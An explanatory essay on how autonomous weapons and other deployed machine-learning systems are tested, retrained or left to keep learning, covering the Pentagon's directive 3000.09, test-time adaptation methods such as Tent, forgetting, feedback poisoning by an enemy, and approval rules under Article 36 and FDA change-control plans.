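The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires realistic tests that provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. A weapon must also complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get further input from the operator, which requires it to detect when it has reached a limit.

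Unless an exception applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. For the second approval, they must verify that monitoring is in place to identify changes in the environment, the input data or the weapon's use that could contribute to failures. They must also verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

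Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, a modified weapon needs a new review if its intended environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from those already approved. Adapting a weapon approved for the desert to the forests of the Philippines, for example, could require such a review. The directive does not specify how large a difference must be to count as substantial, and it does not set a maximum failure rate. A senior official must oversee the development of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

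The exceptions to the senior review are broad. Weapons that engage only targets selected by an operator do not need it, and neither do supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against incoming attacks by engaging equipment rather than people. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. All these weapons must still undergo testing.

The Department of Defense's manual requires testers to keep an independent test set that they do not share with developers, so that developers cannot tune a model to the test. This set must include out-of-distribution examples as well as familiar ones. The manual suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the environment of use. Testers must also consider whether compressing a model to fit the fielded hardware changes its behaviour, and they must make it possible,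 after fielding, to detect changes in the data promptly.

The out-of-distribution examples test how a model handles novelties that the testers thought of. A score of 80% on them does not estimate the model's accuracy on novelties in general, because the testers chose the examples and nobody knows how often similar ones will occur. The manual also excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature, so it does not cover large language models or policies learned by trial and error, such as those of the racing drones.

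The White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update to the directive and a review every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The memorandum also ordered officials to submit standardised test methods within 120 days, which they will publish only "where appropriate".

Annual reviews could help the rules keep up with new models, but they also create regular opportunities to weaken the rules. The memorandum calls for rigorous testing and, in the same list of policies, for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Congress may also set limits. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports on one proposal. If it became law, the Pentagon could not change those requirements by itself, whereas it can change a directive.

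In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) argues that the Pentagon should modernise its testing rather than eliminate it, and should invest in test environments and in teams that try to make systems fail. Severely cutting its capacity to test could endanger soldiers and discourage them from using AI, since how widely AI is used will depend on trust. Steckler expects reviews to speed up in a war with a major power. New terrain and countermeasures would then make earlier test results less relevant, and officials would have less time to replace them.

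## Retraining, learning in the field, or staying fixed

When the environment changes, a frozen model and its test results both go out of date. Its operator can replace the weights at intervals, let them change while the system runs, or keep them fixed and restrict where the system operates.

### The delay in periodic retraining

To prepare a new release of the vehicle detector, developers collect recent pictures from the field and people label them. Engineers then train the model on both new and old pictures, testers check it on pictures not used in training, and the new weights go out to the drones. By the time the weights arrive, even the newest training pictures are no longer recent. The table shows a plausible schedule.

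| Step | Weeks added to the average age of the new data |
|---|---|
| Collection, spread over two weeks | 1 |
| Labelling | 2 |
| Training | 0.5 |
| Testing | 2 |
| Release to every drone | 0.5 |
| Total | 6 |

Suppose accuracy falls by one percentage point for every week that has passed since the data were collected. A new release is then already six points below its best on the day it arrives. If releases come every eight weeks, the loss grows to 14 points just before the next one, and the average is ten. In general,

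average loss = r × (d + T/2)

where r is the weekly fall in accuracy, d the age of the data at release and T the time between releases. Weekly releases would reduce the average loss to 6.5 points. No release schedule could bring it below six, because shortening T does nothing to d. Cutting a week each from labelling and testing would save two points, as much as halving the time between releases.

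Changes in war are often sudden. If the enemy introduces a new decoy on a random day, the developers next collect data about four weeks later on average, and the release comes six weeks after that, so the decoy works for about ten weeks. An enemy who switches decoys every five weeks retires each one before the correction for it arrives.

A release can also make a system worse. One of Waymo's software updates led its cars to pass stopped school buses. When a military retrains a model for one theatre, as with Maven in Ukraine, the model may lose accuracy elsewhere. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that repeatedly tuning a weapon for a narrow setting can overfit it, so that it does worse in environments that its training covered but its field tests did not. Developers can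 catch some of these failures by running every release on the old test sets as well as the new one.

### Adapting without labels

Labelling takes up a third of the six weeks, and test-time adaptation does without it. The best-known method is Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Tent*. It works on the normalisation layers found in many image networks, which rescale each feature x in two steps:

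x̄ = (x − μ) / σ

x′ = γ × x̄ + β

Here μ and σ are the feature's average and standard deviation, and γ and β are weights. A frozen model keeps the μ and σ of its training data, while Tent recalculates them from each new batch of pictures. Suppose a feature averages 10 in the desert, with a standard deviation of 2. The first step turns a truck's reading of 12 into (12 − 10) / 2 = 1. Snow then raises every reading by 6. With the old average, the truck's value becomes (18 − 10) / 2 = 4, which the later layers may never have received before. With the new average of 16, the value is (18 − 16) / 2 = 1 again.

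Tent also adjusts γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the model's weights, to lower the average entropy of the model's predictions. Entropy measures uncertainty and is zero when the model gives one category a probability of 100%. Wang and colleagues chose to lower it because, on corrupted pictures, more confident predictions were right more often. On ImageNet pictures with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, Tent had an error rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recalculating the averages alone.

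But Tent cannot check whether a prediction is right. If a model gives a truck a 60% probability of being a tank, the update pushes that probability up. Because the same γ and β apply to every picture, the next truck is also more likely to be classified as a tank. When most of a model's predictions are wrong to begin with, the updates can make it less accurate. When Wang and colleagues tried Tent on house numbers with a network trained on handwritten digits, the error rate rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

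Over time, the errors can build up until the model gives the same few answers to everything, which researchers call collapse. A model that labels every picture "tank" with complete confidence has zero entropy, the best possible score by Tent's measure.

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested for collapse with streams of 7.5 million images in which one kind of corruption gradually gave way to another. On the easiest streams, the unadapted network was right 34.1% of the time and Tent only 3.9%. Recalculating the averages without changing any weights gave 42.6%. The researchers' own method, which restored the original weights after every 1,000 batches, reached 49.3%, better than every earlier method they tested.

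### Newer tests of adaptation

Models can still collapse with more recent methods. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) tested many of these methods on the same kind of stream in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, and the table gives the accuracy of some of them.

| Method | Easy streams | Hard streams |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9% | 1.3% |
| ETA (2022) | 43.2% | 0.3% |
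| PALM (2025) | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| ROID (2024) | 49.9% | 12.5% |
| ROID with full resets at fixed intervals | 49.7% | 15.4% |
| ROID with selective resets | 51.4% | 22.2% |

The selective resets in the last row are Lim and colleagues' own method. It measures how heavily the predictions concentrate on a few categories and resets part of the network when this concentration rises above its recent average. It starts with the layers nearest the output, where corruption from wrong labels tends to begin, and resets more layers if the rise is larger. A batch that really does contain mostly one kind of object can trigger an unnecessary reset even if the model isn't collapsing. This did not matter much in the researchers' tests, since some unnecessary resets even improved accuracy. The improvement on the hard streams is large, but the network still got 78% of those pictures wrong.

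Results from shorter tests are more favourable. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested Tent under 75 combinations of corruption and severity and found an average gain of 13.3 percentage points. Recalculating the averages alone accounted for 12.2 of those points. Each method they tested lowered accuracy under six or seven of the 75 conditions, mostly mild ones in which the unadapted model was already right at least 90% of the time. They saw no collapse in a continuous stream of 256 batches, but Press and colleagues used streams of more than 100,000 batches, so the shorter test can't rule out a slow collapse.

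Adaptation also takes time. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) sent pictures to a network at the fastest rate it could handle without adapting. Tent took about 2.4 times as long per batch, so it processed only 41% of the batches. With the missed pictures counted as wrong, its accuracy was 16.6%, compared with 18.2% for the unadapted network. Recalculating the averages took almost no extra time and raised accuracy to 30.8%.

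In another test, Sreeram and colleagues let each method adapt for a total of one second and then froze the result. Five of the six methods that change weights were then right only 0.1% of the time, in most cases because the stored averages had not had time to settle. An operator who wants to stop adapting should therefore go back to the original model instead of freezing the adapted one.

Recalculating the averages provided much of the benefit in these tests with less risk, but it depends on each batch containing a normal mix of objects. If a drone follows a convoy through the snow, every picture shows a truck with a reading of 18. The new average is also 18, so the truck's value falls from 1 to 0, the same as an ordinary scene's.

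Most of these tests changed image quality but kept the categories the same. Test-time adaptation helps much less when the correct answers change. It cannot detect, for example, that an army has taken over the civilian trucks. When a new kind of vehicle appears, Tent raises the model's confidence that it belongs to one of the old categories, which weakens any alarm that relies on low confidence.

### Forgetting and losing the ability to learn

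In continual learning, the system keeps training on what happens in deployment, usually with some form of feedback. One difficulty is forgetting, in which training on new examples spoils what the model learned from old ones. Suppose a single weight w serves two tasks. The old task's loss is (w − 1)² and the new task's is (w − 3)². Training on the new task alone moves w from 1 to 3, which raises the loss on the old task from 0 to 4. Developers can add a penalty for moving away from the old value:

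(w − 3)² + λ × (w − 1)²

With λ = 1, training stops at w = 2, where each task has a loss of 1. A larger λ protects the old skill and slows the learning of the new one. Real networks have many weights, so training can often find settings that work for both tasks, especially if developers keep some old examples in the training data.

*TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports an extreme example of forgetting. Researchers trained Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, only on robot movements. Its score on a yes-or-no test of whether particular objects are in a picture fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model had probably stopped answering in the required form, and some of its knowledge of objects may have survived. Mixing in an equal amount of general image data did not prevent the decline.

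The evidence on forgetting in robot models is mixed. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) found severe forgetting when researchers trained robot models on one set of real-world demonstrations after another. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that such models resist forgetting. The training method may explain some of the difference. The first paper cites earlier work in which robot models largely avoided forgetting when trained by reinforcement learning on their own attempts.

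Forgetting can also be useful. Pavan and colleagues contrast a pressure sensor, which should discard its old calibration after it drifts, with a brain–machine interface, which has to keep its existing commands as it learns new ones.

A network that trains for a very long time can also become worse at learning new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues showed this with ImageNet pictures and reinforcement-learning problems in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). Standard networks gradually lost the ability to learn until they did no better than a shallow network, which has very few layers. An earlier version, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), describes sequences of thousands of tasks, so a system that updates a few times a year may never reach this point.

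A network can lose plasticity when some of its units stop responding. If training pushes a ReLU unit so far that it outputs zero for every picture, changing its weights slightly has no effect on the loss, so training can no longer revive it. Prakash, He and colleagues give a more general explanation in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. They found that before a network fails to learn a new task, the loss becomes almost flat in most directions, so the gradient gives little information about how to change the weights. Dohare and colleagues proposed continual backpropagation, which repeatedly resets a small number of little-used units to random values during ordinary training. In their experiments, this preserved the networks' ability to learn.

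### Missing feedback and false lessons

A system in the field can learn only from the outcomes it observes, and its own decisions affect which ones it observes. In the forest example, a patrol goes out only if the estimated probability of a vehicle is above 0.6. Suppose the model estimates 0.5 for a certain kind of clearing where the true probability is 0.8. No patrol goes there, so no feedback ever corrects the estimate. Sending occasional patrols to places with low estimates would reveal the mistake, but the commander has to accept in advance that some of them will find nothing.

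An opponent can also supply misleading feedback. Suppose a detector keeps count of how many vehicles with a white stripe turn out to be civilian, and the count so far is 10 out of 20. The enemy drives 80 harmless striped trucks past the drones, which raises the count to 90 out of 100, and then paints the stripe on its tanks. An enemy can discover a frozen model's existing weaknesses but can't create new ones by feeding it examples after deployment. Periodic retraining on field data carries the same danger as continual learning, although people have a chance to notice the unusual number of striped trucks before the retrained model is released.

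### A robot that retrains itself

A robot often gets feedback from its own movements within a fraction of a second. Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, used this to decide when a robot should start learning again. Their robots have a policy and a learned world model, which predicts the next 15 steps. For each measured quantity x, such as a joint angle, the system later calculates how far the predictions were off:

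error = (1/15) × [ |x̂₁ − x₁| + … + |x̂₁₅ − x₁₅| ]

where x̂ is the predicted value. It does the same for the reward. If either error moves more than three standard deviations from its recent average, retraining begins. The robot keeps operating and collects new data, the world model trains on them, and the policy practises inside the updated world model. Retraining ends when the errors, the reward and several internal measures have settled.

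In a simulation of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, the researchers cut the maximum speed of the motors in one hind leg to a third. The robot stumbled and sometimes fell, but its walk became stable again after an average of about four minutes across nine runs. They also report a run in which the measures never settled, so the system ended the attempt.

The researchers then moved a policy from simulation to a physical one-tenth-scale car. At first the car drove jerkily and crashed into the track walls, but its driving became stable after about eight minutes. After a little over half an hour, its reward was close to its level in simulation. When the researchers put socks on the rear wheels to make them slip, the reward fell by about 20%. The average prediction error hardly changed, because a clear error in the car's predicted rate of turning was averaged with the errors in other measurements. The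 system also monitored the reward, and the car learned to drive a little more slowly.

Hitting a wall is acceptable for a car of this size but not for a robotaxi. Domberg and Schildbach acknowledge that a reinforcement-learning agent usually has to make a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it, which often rules the method out. They compare two damaged robots. A robot that inspects a factory only needs to relearn enough to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic, since further experiments might damage the equipment around it. A rover on another planet has no mechanic, so it may have to keep experimenting even at the risk of further damage.

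### The argument that learning should never stop

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that learning in the field should be normal for many systems trained by reinforcement learning. They call the usual practice "train-then-fix", in which a company freezes a policy and retrains it when its performance has declined unacceptably. Performance over time therefore follows a sawtooth pattern.

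Their argument applies to what they call measurable deployment, in which the system still receives a trustworthy reward after release. It also assumes, as in Javed and Sutton's big world argument, that the environment is too large for the system to find the best policy before release. If no policy within reach is best in every situation, and the reward keeps showing where the current policy falls short, a system that keeps learning can do better than one that stops. They list four reasons conditions change: the system's own actions, outside changes, new goals, and situations nobody has met before. They accept that a program that has solved checkers has nothing left to learn.

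Behdin and colleagues give two commercial examples. Cursor Tab suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers use the programmers' reactions to train new versions, and they have the data for the next version 1.5 to 2 hours after releasing the last. The company reported 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. The ride company Lyft let its system for matching drivers with passengers learn from the results of its matches. Drivers completed millions of additional rides a year, and annual revenue rose by more than $30 million.

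These are good examples of continual learning where feedback is plentiful and mistakes do little harm. A programmer can ignore a bad suggestion, and a poor match usually means a longer wait. The results are weaker evidence about continual learning in robots, whose mistakes can injure people, and in target recognition, where the correct answer often never becomes available.

Cursor's practice also shows that periodic retraining and continual learning differ in degree. If data are two hours old at release and releases come every two hours, the average delay is three hours. In the earlier example, where accuracy falls by one point a week, that delay would lower accuracy by about 0.02 points instead of ten. Behdin and colleagues agree that regular retraining is a form of adaptation, but they object that people usually decide when and how it happens, which limits the system to what those people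 have noticed.

### The argument for keeping what was tested

The opposing argument is that a system that changes itself is no longer the one that passed the tests. Running 3,000 trials without a failure limits the failure rate to about 0.1%, but only for the weights that were tested. Repeating the trials for a new version every two hours would take 36,000 trials a day. Pavan and colleagues list the inability to validate the final model before it is used among the basic constraints on devices that learn in the field.

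Testers could try to assess the learning process instead. They might let 60 robots learn for a month each under varied conditions and count how many become dangerous. If none does, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5% on the chance that a month of learning goes wrong. This bound is much weaker than 0.1%, the test is far more expensive, and the result applies only to conditions like those in which the robots learned.

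Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy is not safe either, because it gets worse as the world changes. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy that can take over if the learning system behaves unexpectedly. This is a fair objection to treating an old test result as permanent. But an operator can also respond to a decline by restricting or withdrawing a fixed system, so the decline alone does not prove that the system should change itself.

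A compromise is to let part of the system learn within fixed limits. A delivery robot might learn how hard to brake on wet floors while a separate program caps its speed and keeps it away from stairs. Testers can check these limits once, and they apply whatever the robot learns. This works only for dangers that a simple rule can describe. For example, a speed limit or map boundary cannot stop a detector that keeps learning from starting to confuse ambulances with troop carriers.

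### When a changed model needs new approval

The main international rule for weapons is Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out its own reviews and does not have to publish them. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy.

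Article 36 does not define "new" or mention software. The ICRC's guidance on these reviews extends them to existing weapons after a modification. Retraining a target-recognition model should often count as a modification, because the same missile may then strike different objects. If the update only corrects the model's handling of fog, the lawyers may need little more than new test results. If it adds a category of target, they have to consider whether the weapon may lawfully attack such targets and how well it can distinguish them from civilian objects. A weapon that learns continually has no obvious moment for a second review, so a review before fielding would have to cover everything the weapon might learn.

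The Pentagon's directive does not define "substantial" changes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that it also does not specify how often officials should re-evaluate models that developers retrain or that keep learning. British guidance from 2024 proposes certification and outside audits, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that it does not explain how to validate adaptive models.

Medical regulation offers a possible pattern for updating deployed models. Since a 2022 change in US law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. In a plan for AI software, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each version. It also assesses the benefits and risks of those changes. It can then release updates that follow the approved plan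 without submitting a new application, though a change outside the plan may need one.

A similar plan for the vehicle detector might allow retraining on new pictures of vehicle types already on its list. Each version would have to miss fewer than 1% of tanks and stay below a set rate of false alarms on civilian vehicles, both on recent pictures and on the original desert test set. Independent testers would hold both test sets, and every drone would keep the previous weights in case the new ones caused problems. Adding a new type of target or a new theatre would require a full review.

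Such a plan would reduce delay as well as paperwork. If each release needed a separate four-week approval, the data would be ten weeks old on arrival, and the average loss would rise from 10 points to 14. Approving the procedure in advance avoids that wait and keeps the tests.

The pattern may not work well in war. A hospital can often find out later whether a diagnosis was right, and diseases do not deliberately change their appearance to defeat a particular scanner, as an enemy might. The FDA is also independent of the manufacturers it regulates, whereas armed forces usually approve their own weapons. A plan written in peacetime can cover only expected changes, so it may omit the most urgent update needed in a war.

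### Matching the approach to the setting

The best choice depends on how fast conditions change, how soon reliable feedback arrives, whether the system has a connection to its developers, and how serious an error would be. The table lists likely choices for six settings.

| Setting | Speed of change | Feedback | Connection | Cost of an error | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm in a fenced cell | Slow and mostly controlled | Quick, from inspecting parts | Good | Moderate | Fixed model, with regular recalibration |
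| Code suggestions | Fast | Immediate and plentiful | Constant | Low | Continual learning |
| Robotaxi fleet | Days to months | Partial, from incidents and staff | Usually good | High | Tested releases, with restrictions until they arrive |
| Drifting pressure sensor | Steady | Occasional reference readings | Often weak | Usually low | Small adjustments on the device, within limits |
| Damaged planetary rover | Sudden | Quick, from its own movements | Slow | High, but so is the cost of staying stuck | Cautious learning on the spot |
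| Target recognition under jamming | Fast, and chosen by the enemy | Rare and easy to fake | Unreliable | Very high | Fixed model, with narrow limits on its use |

Pavan and colleagues note that if nothing changes after deployment, collecting more labelled data and retraining a model elsewhere improves it more reliably than having it learn in the field. Developers can't quickly help either the rover or the jammed weapon, but the rover can measure whether its wheels are moving it forward, while the weapon may never receive data on what it hit.

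For the weapon, the owner can at least set an expiry date. Suppose a detector was 95% accurate when its data were collected, loses one percentage point a week, and must stay above 85%. It expires ten weeks after collection. If preparing the release takes six of those weeks, the detector can be used for only four. With a new release only every eight weeks, the drones would have to operate without automatic recognition half the time, unless the developers shortened the process or the commander accepted more errors.
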